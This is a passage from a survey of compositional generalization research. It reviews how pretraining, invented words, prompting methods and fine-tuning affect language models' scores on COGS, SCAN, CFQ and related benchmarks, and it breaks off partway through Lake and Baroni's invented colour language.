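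One way to settle the ambiguity is to build the intended answer into the model. Jabbar and colleagues consider it legitimate, for example, to build in the assumption that subjects and objects are the same kind of phrase. Yao and Koller report that two parsers with built-in linguistic structure scored 78% and 93% on the modified subjects of COGS. For SLOG, *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (Wei, 2026) describes a parser whose grammatical categories specify whether a word combines with what is to its left or right. With a strong pretrained encoder, it scored 94.5% on subjects with prepositional phrases and 90.7% overall. These results show that the tasks can be solved with the right assumptions, but here the designer supplied assumptions that a network trained from scratch would have to learn.

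### What people do with the same gap

Kim and Smolensky (2024), in *Structural Generalization of Modification in Adult Learners of an Artificial Language*, accept that the data are ambiguous but deny that this makes the test unfair. In their view, the test is meant to show which of several possible conclusions a learner prefers. If people reliably prefer the broader conclusion, it is reasonable to want the same from a model. Nobody had checked whether people prefer it after seeing modifiers in only one position.

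Adult English speakers were taught an invented language with eight words: five shape names, two verbs and one adjective. The verb came first, then the subject, then the object, and the adjective followed its noun. Participants watched short videos, such as one of a shape hitting another, and learned to type the matching sentence. In the 20 training examples, the adjective occurred only with grammatical objects, but some test videos required it with the subject.

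In the first experiment, the adjective meant "blue". Of 68 participants, 26 learned the training sentences perfectly, and they produced the new structure in 88% of the cases that called for it. They could have been copying English, which allows "the blue star" in any position. In the second experiment, the adjective therefore meant that a shape had cracked as a result of the collision. English can express such a result for an object, as in "The man wiped the table clean", but not for a subject. "The man wiped the table exhausted" can't mean that the wiping exhausted him. Of 112 participants, 55 learned the training sentences, and they produced the new structure in 68% of cases. Twenty-seven of the 55 produced it every time, apart from slips in individual words, and only seven consistently left the adjective off subjects.

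So most of the successful learners generalized beyond the position they had observed. The percentages exclude participants who failed to learn the training sentences, more than half in each experiment. The experiments also used adjectives as modifiers rather than prepositional phrases. Kim and Smolensky had tried prepositional phrases in pilot studies, but only 10% of participants learned that version of the language.

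Jabbar and colleagues object that the second experiment doesn't rule out help from English. A participant who typed the words for "hit circle cracked triangle" may have meant "The broken circle hit the triangle", which is ordinary English with a modified subject. They also object to comparing adults, who have a lifetime of language experience, with a network trained from scratch. This second objection is more serious, and a better adjective would not remove it. The experiments show that people who already speak a language tend to extend modifiers to new positions, but they can't show that a learner with no language should do so from the COGS data alone.

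Children, unlike the network, do hear some modified subjects, though rarely. In a collection of speech addressed to children, Kim and Linzen found prepositional phrases on the subject 13 times and on the object more than 100 times, as well as many free-standing phrases such as "a disk from a game". Jabbar and colleagues therefore recommend also testing models pretrained on ordinary language. In their own trial, a pretrained model, T5, scored 0.76 on the modified subjects of ReCOGS after fine-tuning.

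## COGS with invented words: what pretraining had already supplied

The pretraining on ordinary English that Jabbar and colleagues recommend can also supply the combinations left out of the COGS training data. A network trained from scratch on Kim and Linzen's data encounters "hedgehog" in only one sentence, as the subject. Google pretrained T5, a Transformer released in 2019, on about a trillion tokens (words and pieces of words) from C4, a collection of mostly English web text. C4 almost certainly contains many sentences with "hedgehog" as the object.

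Kim, Linzen and Smolensky (2022), in *Uncontrolled Lexical Exposure Leads to Overestimation of Compositional Generalization in Pretrained Models*, point out that this breaks the design of COGS because the model has already had evidence about the withheld role and far more than one example of the word. They compare this to the psychologist Jean Berko's 1958 "wug" test, in which people have to give the plural of an invented noun. If the noun were "slug", they could answer correctly from memory.

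Any test that uses ordinary words probably has the same problem. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports that about 99.9% of the words in common benchmarks, such as MMLU's exam questions, occur in each of three large web collections, including C4. That figure measures only whether a word occurs, not its role in the sentence.

### Letter strings and new embeddings

Kim and colleagues replaced the restricted words of COGS in both the sentences and the logical forms. In one version, the replacements were strings of letters such as "bahufowu", none of which turned up in a search of C4. T5 breaks these new words into pieces that are already in its vocabulary.

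In the other version, each replacement was a new entry in the vocabulary. A model stores a vector, or *embedding*, for every entry, and these new embeddings had not been used in pretraining. Kim and colleagues set their starting values in three ways: with random numbers, with the average of the existing embeddings plus some noise, and with spare embeddings that T5 had never used.

They also wrote a control set of 12,000 sentences in which the restricted words keep the roles they had in training. If the training sentence is "The bahufowu ate the cake", the control set might have "The bahufowu ate the donut", and the generalization set might have "The girl saw the bahufowu". They then fine-tuned T5-base, which has about 220 million weights, five times on each modified training set. In every run they checked that the model had learned the exposure examples perfectly.

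| Restricted words | All 21 types | 18 lexical types | Control set (trained roles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English ("hedgehog") | 83.3% | 96.3% | 97.3% |
| Long random strings ("rkijtgjqamjtwsmcbi") | 68.1% | 78.6% | 78.3% |
| Short random strings ("dvalcxw") | 69.2% | 79.8% | 75.0% |
| Long pronounceable strings ("tayutenotipevobe") | 69.0% | 79.5% | 73.9% |
| Short pronounceable strings ("bahufowu") | 64.2% | 74.0% | 69.9% |
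| New embeddings, random start | 32.3% | 36.8% | 79.3% |
| New embeddings, average start | 6.0% | 7.0% | 37.9% |
| New embeddings, spare entries | 5.9% | 6.8% | 40.4% |

The 83.3% in the first row comes almost entirely from lexical generalization. A model that got every lexical item right and every structural item wrong would score 85.7%. T5-base scored 5.3% on the three structural types, and the largest version of T5 scored 0.6%.

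### What the drop measures

Kim and colleagues describe the loss of 14 to 19 points with letter strings as the amount by which earlier work had overestimated compositional generalization. The control set suggests a different reading. With long random strings, the model was right 78.3% of the time when the word kept its old role and 78.6% when the role was new. In the other three conditions it did slightly better in new roles. The two sets contain different sentences, so differences of a few points mean little, but there is no sign that the new role caused extra difficulty. The model had trouble with the strange word wherever it occurred. Long strings did no worse than short ones, which suggests that the trouble was not due to spelling mistakes, even though the model has to copy the string exactly into its answer.

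This loss still matters for the score on ordinary COGS, because the benchmark is meant to test what a model can do with a word after a single example, and T5 had already seen many examples of "hedgehog". But the results with letter strings don't show that T5 relied on having seen "hedgehog" as a grammatical object.

When the new embeddings started from random values, accuracy in trained roles was 79.3%, about as good as with letter strings, but accuracy in new roles was only 36.8%, so recombination itself suffered. The model could write the new tokens, since about 97% of its answers on the lexical types contained at least one of them, but the answers were often wrong. Kim and colleagues note that a system that applied rules to symbols would not be this sensitive to the form of a word once it had learned the training examples.

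A new embedding does not always have this effect. Wilson, Petty and Frank (2023), in *How Abstract Is Linguistic Generalization in Large Language Models?*, added two invented nouns to three pretrained BERT-family models, which predict missing words. They trained the new embeddings on 12 sentences such as "I sprayed the THAX onto the door" and kept all other weights fixed. The models then chose which noun belonged in a gap, across 78 sentence structures, including "It was the THAX that the GORX was sprayed with". They chose correctly in 81–89% of cases, where guessing would give 50%.

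Choosing between two words is much easier than writing a whole logical form, so the scores are not comparable. The fixed weights may also have helped, as they did in Patel and colleagues' SCAN experiment with 50 verbs. Kim and colleagues let all the weights change, and nobody has shown how much of the drop they found would remain if they hadn't.

In tests by Wilson and colleagues, models did less well with an invented verb. They applied what they had learned about its subject and object to questions, which keep the order of the words around the verb, but often failed on passives, which reverse it. COGS also requires models to generalize from active to passive, so even its lexical generalization types may draw on different abilities.

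*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) offers a more general explanation for failures like the one with "hedgehog". A network's internal representations may be compositional only for the pairs of word and role that occurred in training. If so, pretraining on the web would help by supplying more of these pairs. The argument rests on a thought experiment about word2vec, a simple system that stores one vector per word, and extending it to larger networks is still conjecture.

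### More pretraining, worse results?

To test whether pretraining itself was the cause, Kim and colleagues pretrained copies of T5-small, a smaller version of the model, on different amounts of text. They then fine-tuned each copy on COGS with randomly initialized new embeddings.

| Tokens of pretraining | Trained roles | New roles (lexical types) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 90.2% | 87.4% |
| 1 million | 83.4% | 79.1% |
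| 5 million | 72.7% | 70.3% |
| 25 million | 65.2% | 62.8% |
| 50 million | 68.6% | 60.2% |
| 100 million | 94.2% | 91.8% |
| 1 billion | 88.3% | 84.2% |
| 1 trillion (the released T5-small) | 80.2% | 32.6% |

They call this *inverse scaling*, in which more data makes a model worse. The network with no pretraining did far better on new roles than the released model, but the rows between them do not show a steady decline. Accuracy falls as the data grows to 50 million tokens, then jumps at 100 million. The correlation between the amount of data and overall generalization is weak (−0.29, p = 0.07).

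The gap between trained and new roles, which is the better measure of recombination, stays between 2 and 9 points for models pretrained on up to a billion tokens, then reaches 48 in the released model. So the evidence that pretraining damages recombination comes almost entirely from one model. That model was also trained on different text, since it used C4 while Kim and colleagues trained their own copies on Wikipedia.

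### The same replacement on other benchmarks

*The Validity of Evaluation Results* (Sun, Williams and Hupkes, 2023) repeated the experiment with letter strings on COGS and extended it to the "turn left" split of SCAN. The models included networks trained from scratch and BART, another pretrained model.

| | COGS, original words | COGS, letter strings | "Turn left", original words | "Turn left", letter strings |
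|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 (pretrained) | 83% | 48–50% | 70% | 18–20% |
| BART (pretrained) | 79% | 34–45% | 63% | 24–38% |
| Transformer from scratch | 56% | 57–58% | 65% | 60–62% |
| Recurrent network from scratch | 21% | 22–23% | 61% | 59–69% |

The networks trained from scratch are a control. They started with no more information about "hedgehog" than about "bahufowu", and the replacement made little difference. The letter strings are therefore not harder in themselves, and the drop has to do with pretraining. The drop is large enough that, with invented words, T5 falls behind a Transformer that started from random weights.

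T5 lost about twice as many points on COGS here as in the 2022 experiment. Kim and colleagues had trained for five times as long on the modified data as on the original, which may explain some of the difference.

Sun and colleagues had no control set with new words in old roles, but their results on GeoQuery allow a rough comparison. In GeoQuery, a model must translate human-written questions about US geography into database queries. Letter strings lowered T5's score by 3 to 4 points on a random split, and by 11 points on a split designed so that the test combinations differed from those in training. This suggests that invented words can make recombination harder too, although the second split was much harder even without them.

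### German, French, program code and proteins

If T5 did well on COGS because its pretraining data contained English sentences about hedgehogs, models pretrained on other material should do worse. *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers* (Orhan, 2021) had already compared several such models, all with the T5-base architecture. The table gives their accuracy on COGS and on the "jump" split of SCAN.

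| Pretraining data | COGS | SCAN "jump" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 0% |
| Mostly English web text | 83% | 94% |
| 101 languages, less than 5% English | 83% | 10% |
| Mostly program code | 83% | 5% |
| Protein sequences | 16% | 0% |

A smaller model that had learned only to translate German into French also reached 83% on COGS, compared with 63% for the same network trained from scratch. This gain is very unlikely to come from having seen the test's English words in earlier sentences. Orhan concludes that much of what a model learns in pretraining carries over from one language to another, or from code to English, though evidently not from protein sequences to English.

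Two features of the COGS scores limit this conclusion. All four successful models score close to the 86% that a model can reach without structural generalization, so the test can't show whether English text would have helped more than code. The 32% baseline is also low. Orhan notes that large networks are hard to train from scratch on small datasets, and other researchers have trained a Transformer to 81% on COGS without pretraining. Some of the benefit of pretraining may therefore come simply from better starting weights.

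In the "jump" results, by contrast, English pretraining raised accuracy from 0% to 94%, while the multilingual model and the code model stayed at or below 10%. We would expect this if T5 already treated "jump" as a verb like "walk" and "run". But the German–French model scored 63%, so familiarity with the English word can't be the only way to succeed.

A German–French model copes with "hedgehog" better than T5 copes with "bahufowu", which is puzzling because each word should be unfamiliar to its model. Performance may depend on how much the restricted word differs from the others. All the English nouns in COGS are foreign to the German–French model, and they all start as random vectors in a network trained from scratch. In T5, the ordinary nouns already resemble one another, but the invented word does not resemble them. This would explain why the replacement harms only pretrained models.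 It fits less well with the results for new embeddings that started from the average of the existing ones, which did worse than random ones despite starting closer to the ordinary words.

A test on newer models gave a similar result. *Teaching Small Language Models to Learn Logic through Meta-Learning* (2025) fine-tuned three sizes of the language model Qwen-2.5 on logic problems whose terms were invented words. Replacing these with other invented words made little difference, but replacing them with symbols such as "x2435" lowered accuracy sharply. With the symbols, the largest model scored 58% after ordinary fine-tuning and 87% after training on many small tasks designed to teach it how to learn from examples. The test did not withhold any word from a particular role during training, so it shows only how the models handle strange terms.

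Invented words have also become a standard precaution in studies of current language models. *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (2026) used them in all three of its experiments so that a model could not succeed by recalling a phrase. The experiments compared when models and people accept a new combination and when they avoid one, as English speakers avoid "the asleep cat". According to the paper's subtitle, models "coerce, but do not preempt", meaning that they interpret unusual combinations but don't learn to avoid the ones that speakers reject. However, Fu and Liu still used the standard SCAN and COGS in 2026.

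### Modified subjects after pretraining

When an invented noun replaces a real one, a model can't use what it knows about the real word, but it still knows English sentence structure. Jabbar and colleagues wanted to use that knowledge. On the modified subjects of ReCOGS, they compare T5-base, which scored 0.76, with the Transformer that Wu and colleagues trained from scratch, which scored 0.00. On names seen only in isolation, accuracy rose from 0.87 to 0.96 for subjects and from 0.50 to 0.91 for objects.

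They attribute this to T5 having already learned from English that subjects can have modifiers. In support, they trained a small network on the ReCOGS sentences alone, without logical forms, and measured the surprisal of the preposition, which is higher when the network assigns it a lower probability. The average was 0.89 in sentences like "Emma ate the cake on the table" and 5.35 in sentences like "The cake on the table burned". For a model that has seen no other English, the test sentences are therefore unusual as sequences of words, apart from any difficulty in working out their meaning.

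Pretraining can't be the whole explanation. The same T5-base averaged 5.3% on the three structural types of the original COGS, so it got at most about 16% of the modified subjects right. Networks trained from scratch stayed below 15% even with the changes made in ReCOGS, so reaching 0.76 seems to require both those changes and pretraining. Jabbar and colleagues also fine-tuned for only four passes through the data, compared with about 80 for the T5 that scored 5.3%, and they did not test whether this mattered.

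### Is it legitimate to fill the gap?

Jabbar and colleagues think that because COGS is about mapping sentences to meanings, a model can be allowed to know beforehand where phrases can occur in English, as any human participant would. Their one condition is that the pretraining data must not teach the mapping itself, directly or indirectly. They consider this a safe assumption for T5, because the T5 paper appeared in October 2019, a year before COGS. The dates don't support the same assumption for models trained on more recent web text.

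Kim and colleagues had already rejected the argument that pretraining is harmless because it is a different task from COGS. The original question, which goes back to Fodor and Pylyshyn, was whether understanding "X saw Y" is enough to understand "Y saw X". This can't be tested on a model that has had any evidence about "Y saw X", even just that such sentences occur. Controlling only the fine-tuning data tests whether a model can adapt to a task in which certain words are distributed unusually, which Kim and colleagues regard as a different question.

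Their objection is convincing for "hedgehog". Other nouns occur in both roles in the COGS data, so a learner has what it needs without pretraining, and an invented word makes the test cleaner with little downside. The objection is weaker for modified subjects, because there the COGS data fit two different grammars and a learner needs outside information to choose between them. If that information comes from English, the test is fair, but it no longer measures generalization from the COGS data alone. T5's 0.76 is evidence that it can connect a familiar English structure to an unfamiliar notation. It remains unknown whether T5 would extend modifiers to a position where it had never seen them.

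To find out, a tester would need a sentence structure that, like the invented words, was absent from the pretraining data. Kim and colleagues explain that this is difficult to arrange. For the test of nested prepositional phrases, a tester would have to find and remove every sentence with three or more levels of nesting from the pretraining data, then retrain the model.

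## SCAN, COGS and CFQ given to large language models

Published scores for large language models on SCAN's length split, where every test answer is longer than any training answer, range from 0% to 99.7%. Much of that spread comes from how researchers posed the task. They have also used CFQ, a benchmark whose designers proposed a way to measure how new a test's combinations are.

### CFQ and its measure of newness

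Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) introduced Compositional Freebase Questions (CFQ) in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*. CFQ contains 239,357 English questions about films, companies and the people connected with them, each with a matching query in the database language SPARQL. For "Who directed Elysium?", the query selects every x₀ that is a person and directed Elysium. A more complex question is "Which female Spanish film producer was M3's spouse?", where M3 stands for a name. A program generated the questions from 443 rules, compared with 38 for SCAN, and recorded which rules it used for each one.

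The parts in CFQ are these individual rules, and a *compound* is a structure that several rules build together. Keysers and colleagues wanted the parts to be about equally common in training and test, and the compounds to differ as much as possible. They measure both with the Chernoff coefficient. If item k makes up a share pₖ of the training data and qₖ of the test data, then

C = Σ pₖ^α qₖ^(1−α),  divergence = 1 − C.

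The divergence is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when training and test have no items in common. For parts, α is 0.5, which treats the two sets alike. For compounds, α is 0.1, so whether a compound occurs in training matters much more than how often it occurs.

Suppose there are only two compounds, "who directed" and "who produced", and they make up 10% and 90% of the test.

| Training shares (directed / produced) | Divergence, α = 0.5 | Divergence, α = 0.1 |
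|---|---|---|
| 10% / 90% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% / 10% | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| 100% / 0% | 0.68 | 0.87 |

For the second row with α = 0.1, the coefficient is 0.9^0.1 × 0.1^0.9 + 0.1^0.1 × 0.9^0.9 ≈ 0.125 + 0.722 = 0.847, so the divergence is about 0.15. In the third row the second term is zero, which leaves a coefficient of 0.126 and a divergence of about 0.87. With α = 0.1, reversing the proportions therefore raises the divergence only a little, while removing the last examples of "who produced" raises it a lot.

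To build a split, an algorithm starts with an empty training set and an empty test set and adds questions to them in turn. At each step it picks the question that keeps both divergences closest to their targets. Keysers and colleagues kept the divergence of the parts at or below 0.02 and pushed that of the compounds as high as it would go. They called the results *maximum compound divergence* (MCD) splits. The three for CFQ have compound divergences of 0.69 to 0.71, compared with 0.18 for a split by answer length. They then trained three kinds of network from scratch:

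| | CFQ, random | CFQ, MCD | SCAN, random | SCAN, MCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network with attention | 97.4% | 14.9% | 99.9% | 6.1% |
| Transformer | 98.5% | 17.9% | 100.0% | 1.1% |
| Universal Transformer | 98.0% | 18.9% | 99.9% | 1.2% |

Accuracy fell steadily on splits between these extremes. Compound divergence accounted for 81–88% of the variation in accuracy on CFQ, and differences in length for 11–22%. The most common error was to leave something out. For example, the best network left out "female" in the question about M3's spouse.

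The divergence measure needs a record of the rules used to generate each example, which human-written questions lack. *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* (2020) avoids this problem by defining parts and compounds from the database query alone. In longest(river), for example, "longest" and "river" are the parts and the whole expression is a compound. A more serious limit for large language models is that the measure counts only the benchmark's own training set and not what a model saw in pretraining.

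### One command in five steps

In 2022, large language models given a few examples in the prompt still did badly on SCAN's length split. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) presented a prompting method that overcame this weakness. The model first breaks a problem into easier subproblems, then solves them in order, with its earlier answers added to the prompt.

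Take "look around right thrice and walk twice". A first prompt, with eight examples of decomposition, leads the model to list four shorter commands. A second prompt, with 14 commands and their explained answers, leads it to solve these and then the whole:

1. "look right": RTURN LOOK
2. "look around right": (RTURN LOOK) × 4
3. "look around right thrice": (RTURN LOOK) × 4 × 3
4. "walk twice": WALK × 2
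5. the full command: (RTURN LOOK) × 4 × 3, then WALK × 2

The answer has 26 actions, more than any training answer in the length split. The model writes repetition as multiplication, in the notation of the programming language Python, and a script expands the result. Zhou and colleagues compared this method with two others on three versions of OpenAI's GPT-3:

| | code-davinci-001 | text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-002 |
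|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 0.4% | 6.0% | 16.7% |
| Chain of thought | 0.0% | 0.0% | 16.2% |
| Least-to-most | 60.7% | 76.0% | 99.7% |

### How much of the rule was in the prompt?

Together, the examples in the prompts come close to an informal grammar of SCAN's language. Zhou and colleagues chose the 14 commands shown with answers to cover the language's full meaning. One of the explanations says that "turn around left" means repeating the output of "turn left" four times. The eight decompositions show the order in which the modifiers apply, with "look right" first, then "look around right", then "look around right thrice".

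This doesn't disqualify the result, since a compositional test is supposed to use familiar rules. But the networks that Lake and Baroni trained had to work out the rules from thousands of commands and answers alone, whereas GPT-3 got explanations. The 99.7% is therefore good evidence that the model can apply a procedure to new commands, but much weaker evidence that it could have found the procedure.

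The decompositions also violate the length split. One of the eight is for "look around right thrice and walk", which belongs to the test set because its answer has 25 actions. The prompt doesn't give that answer, and one command in 3,920 can't noticeably affect the score, but the prompt does show the model how to break up a command of a length that the split was meant to withhold.

The accuracy depended on the model as well as the prompts. None of the 14 answered commands applies "twice" or "thrice" to a phrase with "around" or "opposite", yet code-davinci-002 made only 13 errors in the whole test. Six were on "twice" or "thrice" after "around", and in the other seven it treated "after" as "and". The weaker models made many more errors with the same prompts.

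The chain-of-thought prompt used the same 14 explained answers and lacked only the decomposition, so the decomposition accounts for nearly all of the gain from 16.2% to 99.7%. Decompositions are easy to write for SCAN. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, least-to-most prompting raised accuracy only from 60.9% to 62.4%. The gain was larger on problems with five or more steps, from 39.1% to 45.2%. Zhou and colleagues found that the model could solve almost all of the problems it had failed if they gave it a hand-written decomposition. They remark that someone who has broken a problem into solvable pieces has essentially solved it. By that standard, the people who wrote the eight decompositions for SCAN had already solved a good part of the task. *Route-and-Reason* (2025) reused some of the same examples in a prompt to collect its own SCAN decompositions.

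### From commands to sentences

CFQ and COGS are harder to handle in this way. CFQ has more than 50 types and relations, too many to illustrate in one short prompt, and the translation of a phrase can depend on its context. For example, "art director" can stand for a kind of person or for a person's relation to a particular film. In *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022), Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues extended the method to deal with these difficulties.

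In their version, the model first parses the sentence through a series of prompts that identify its clauses, noun phrases and verb phrases in turn. A matching procedure then picks training examples that together cover as much of the parse as possible. The model next translates a series of simpler but complete sentences, such as "What was produced by an art director", and finally translates the original.

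With code-davinci-002, this method scored 95.0% on CFQ, averaged over the three MCD splits, compared with 90.9% for the best earlier system, which had a specialized architecture. It scored 99.2% on COGS. Structural items make up a seventh of the COGS test, so the model got at least 94% of them right even if all its errors were on those items. Most of the models that Yao and Koller surveyed had scored zero on modified subjects.

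People also contributed a good deal to these results. For CFQ, Drozdov and colleagues wrote the parsing prompts, put a fixed list of basic examples in every prompt, and spent about an hour renaming 52 database properties so that a model could guess them more easily. For COGS, they selected 89 training examples by hand and used a notation without numbered variables, which avoids the difficulties that Wu and colleagues had found. To handle deeply nested sentences, with up to 12 "that" clauses, the procedure repeats a prompt that extracts the outermost clause until none are left, so the model never has to deal with the full depth at once when it identifies the clauses.

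Decomposition made less difference on CFQ than on SCAN. On 500 test questions, the model scored 80.8% with plain examples, 87.2% with a chain of thought and 94.4% with the full method. Well-chosen examples and a vote among 16 answers had already raised the first two scores.

Drozdov and colleagues considered whether the model had seen the test data in pretraining. They argue that if it had, it would have done better with plain examples, and that their method makes the model translate intermediate sentences it can't have seen. This is a reasonable argument that the model didn't simply recall the answers, particularly because the renamed properties changed the form of the correct answers. It doesn't rule out the broader kind of leakage, in which a model has learned from ordinary English how such sentences fit together.

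### Fine-tuning in 2026

Fu and Liu took the more traditional route and trained models on each benchmark's own training set. They used two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, with about 8 and 7 billion weights. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to predict each successive token of the correct answer. In the alternative, reinforcement learning, it writes eight complete answers to each training question, and each answer receives a reward r. Training then makes an answer more or less likely according to

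(r − average reward of the eight) / (standard deviation of the eight).

Fu and Liu tried two rewards. The first was 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. The second gave partial credit for using the right actions and for producing the right pattern, where the pattern of JUMP JUMP LTURN is "the same action twice, then a different one". For both, the starting model had already had some supervised training. The ranges below cover the results for both rewards.

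| | Llama, supervised | Llama, reinforcement | Qwen, supervised | Qwen, reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, length | 11.9% | 18.5–23.4% | 18.4% | 21.8–22.7% |
| SCAN, "turn left" | 69.0% | 70.7–71.5% | 78.1% | 78.8–79.1% |
| COGS | 81.1% | 82.9–83.9% | 82.1% | 83.2% |
| CFQ, average of MCD splits | 81.1% | 83.1–83.9% | 78.7% | 80.5–80.8% |

The CFQ scores are far above the 15–19% that networks trained from scratch scored in 2019, although the compound divergence is the same. Drozdov and colleagues list earlier results for T5 which suggest that model size and query notation both contribute to the difference. The smallest version scored 34.6% and the largest 49.5%, but the largest scored 83.9% when it wrote its queries in a simplified form.

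By contrast, pretraining does not seem to have improved scores on SCAN's length split. The best of Lake and Baroni's small recurrent networks scored 20.8% in 2018.

All the COGS scores are below 85.7%, which a model could reach without any structural generalization, and Fu and Liu don't report lexical and structural items separately. On SLOG, which tests only new structures, Wei lists 40.1% for the large language model LLaMA, about the same as T5's score. LLaMA did much better than T5 on subjects with a prepositional phrase (28.9% against 0.8%), but both scored zero on clauses nested five or more levels deep in the middle of other clauses.

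To analyze the models' errors, Fu and Liu took every run of three tokens in a wrong answer, removed the runs that also occur in the correct answer, and counted how common the rest were in the training answers. On CFQ and GeoQuery, the wrong answers of supervised models contained more common training sequences than those of models trained with reinforcement learning. This suggests that when a supervised model fails on a new combination, it tends to repeat familiar output. But the link between this copying and accuracy is loose. On CFQ, the partial-credit reward reduced copying more than the exact-match reward did, but accuracy was not consistently higher. Fu and Liu also didn't run the analysis on SCAN, where reinforcement learning produced the largest gain.

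On SCAN's length split, a supervised model got 11.0% of commands right with one attempt and 23.8% right at least once in ten attempts. After reinforcement learning with the exact-match reward, the figures were 18.6% and 23.8%. The training made the model more likely to choose a correct answer it could already produce, but hardly increased the number of commands it could solve within ten attempts.

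### How one split can give both 99.7% and 12%

Zhou and colleagues used the same length split and exact-match standard as Fu and Liu. The gap can't be due to the fine-tuned models being newer, because code-davinci-002 scored 16–17% without decomposition, which is within the range of the supervised models.

The fine-tuned models have to write out every action, and one mistake makes the whole answer wrong. A model that got each action right 95% of the time, independently of the others, would get only about 21% of 30-action answers fully right. The models' errors seem to add up in this way. With the partial-credit reward, Llama's answers matched the correct pattern in 92% of positions on average, but only 23% were fully right. Accuracy also fell as answers grew beyond 26 actions.

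With least-to-most prompting, the model writes short expressions instead of full action sequences. (RTURN LOOK) × 4 × 3 stands for 24 actions and is hardly longer than an expression for eight. This removes most of what the length split was designed to test. But short notation isn't enough, since the chain-of-thought prompt also used it and scored only 16.2%. The script that expands the expressions wasn't essential either, because the model could expand them itself with 99.7% accuracy after seeing a few examples. The low scores all came when the model had to get from a long command to the full answer without first having a list of subproblems.

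Fu and Liu therefore measured what a model infers about commands with longer answers from 16,990 short examples, while Zhou and colleagues measured whether a model can follow an explained method when each step is small. A SCAN score means little unless reported with the split, the training data and the form of the prompt.

A model can also learn to break a problem into parts without hand-written examples. In *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) study *harnesses*, the software around a language model that determines what text it receives at each step. In their preferred harness, a long input stays outside the prompt, and the model writes small programs that split it and pass the pieces to separate language model calls. They trained Qwen3-30B with reinforcement learning on only short tasks and tested it on tasks 2 to 64 times longer.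 In the most extreme case, the training inputs had 32,000–64,000 tokens and the test inputs had 2–4 million.

The trained harness did nearly as well on many of the long tasks as on the short ones. The same model without a harness also improved in training, but less of that improvement carried over to the long tasks. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is because each call still receives a familiar kind of input, even when the task as a whole is new. In support, they found that the programs for long tasks resembled successful ones from training. On a task where they could check the individual pieces, the model was about as accurate on them in the long version as in the short one.

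The designers still supplied the means of splitting up the input, but that alone wasn't enough. A model trained in another harness that could also delegate work learned habits, such as reading fixed portions of the text, that failed on longer inputs. These results weaken the objection that successful decomposition always comes from a person, but they don't show how the same training would do on SCAN, because the tasks involve searching and labelling long texts.

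### Asking for the rule instead of the answer

Scores for frontier models of 2025 and 2026 on SCAN, COGS or CFQ seem scarce, and they would be hard to interpret because the datasets, and prompts that explain how to solve them, have been public for years. Xu and colleagues think large language models need a different kind of test. They object to leakage, and they also argue that a correct answer doesn't show whether a model has understood how the parts combine. In their test, the model is given every example and has to write a program that expresses the rule.

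The inputs are strings of four letters, with two possible letters in each position, so there are 16 strings. Each string produces a 4 × 4 grid of dots and asterisks, and each letter determines four of the 16 cells. A program that has found this rule needs eight entries, one for each letter, and each entry links one letter to four cells. Xu and colleagues count this as 8 × (1 + 4) = 40. A program that simply lists all the examples has a size of 16 × (4 + 16) = 320. They add 20 for each wrong output and convert the total L, kept between 40 and 320, into a score:

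score = 100 × (320 − L) / 280.

The idea is that someone who understands how a set of examples is put together can describe it briefly. The table gives average scores for some of the 11 models, which date from 2024 and early 2025. The columns differ only in which cells a letter controls.

| | A row | A 2 × 2 block | A column | Four random cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 95.7 | 57.1 | 27.3 | 0.7 |
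| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.9 | 43.0 | 30.4 | 10.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.7 | 47.6 | 14.7 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.8 | 7.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The rule has the same logical form in every column. Xu and colleagues suggest that rows are easiest because a model reads the grid as a line of text, where cells in the same row are adjacent. The models also relied on the first letter controlling the first row, the second letter the second row, and so on. When the experimenters shuffled this order, o3-mini dropped to 73.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76.6.

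A low score alone doesn't show whether a model failed to find the rule or listed the examples because a list works. GPT-4o wrote short programs that got almost every grid wrong. With random cells, o3-mini wrote programs that were almost always correct but essentially listed the examples. Lack of programming skill is a less likely explanation, since the four models that Xu and colleagues checked could turn a rule stated in English into a correct program at least 98% of the time.

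Xu and colleagues also gave some models eight of the 16 examples and asked for the grids of unseen strings, an ordinary compositional test. The reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2 got 100% right for rows and 86.7% for blocks, but its programs scored only 64.5 and 1.9. Leakage is unlikely to explain the correct answers, because the experimenters generated the mappings for the test. A split is therefore still useful when the task is new, and a model can combine parts correctly without stating the rule compactly. The programs a model writes are also not a safe guide to how it produces its answers, since Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no evidence connecting the two.

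## Invented languages and shapes defined in the prompt

Just as Xu and colleagues made up the link between letters and cells, a tester can invent every part of a problem, define the parts through examples in the prompt, and ask for a combination that the examples leave out. The prompt then contains all the information a model has about the parts. In COGS with invented words, by contrast, only the restricted words were new, and the models were still fine-tuned. Pretraining can still help with the combination rules, since ideas such as "repeat three times" and "reverse the order" are common in ordinary text.

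### Seven words and four colours

The best-known test of this kind comes from Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*. It uses a language of seven invented words. Four of them each stand for a coloured disc, and the other three are functions that do something with the discs of neighbouring words. In one version, the prompt contains 14 examples, including these:

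| Instruction | Answer |
|---|---|
| gazzer | green |
| fep | red |
| dax | yellow |
| blicket | pink |
| fep zup dax | red yellow red |
| dax wif | yellow yellow yellow |
| dax kiki blicket | pink yellow |
| blicket kiki fep wif | red red red pink |

One of the test instructions is "gazzer zup fep kiki dax wif".

1. The last example in the table shows that "kiki" applies after the other functions. If "wif" came last, the answer would be "red pink" three times over. So "kiki" divides the test instruction into "gazzer zup fep" and "dax wif".
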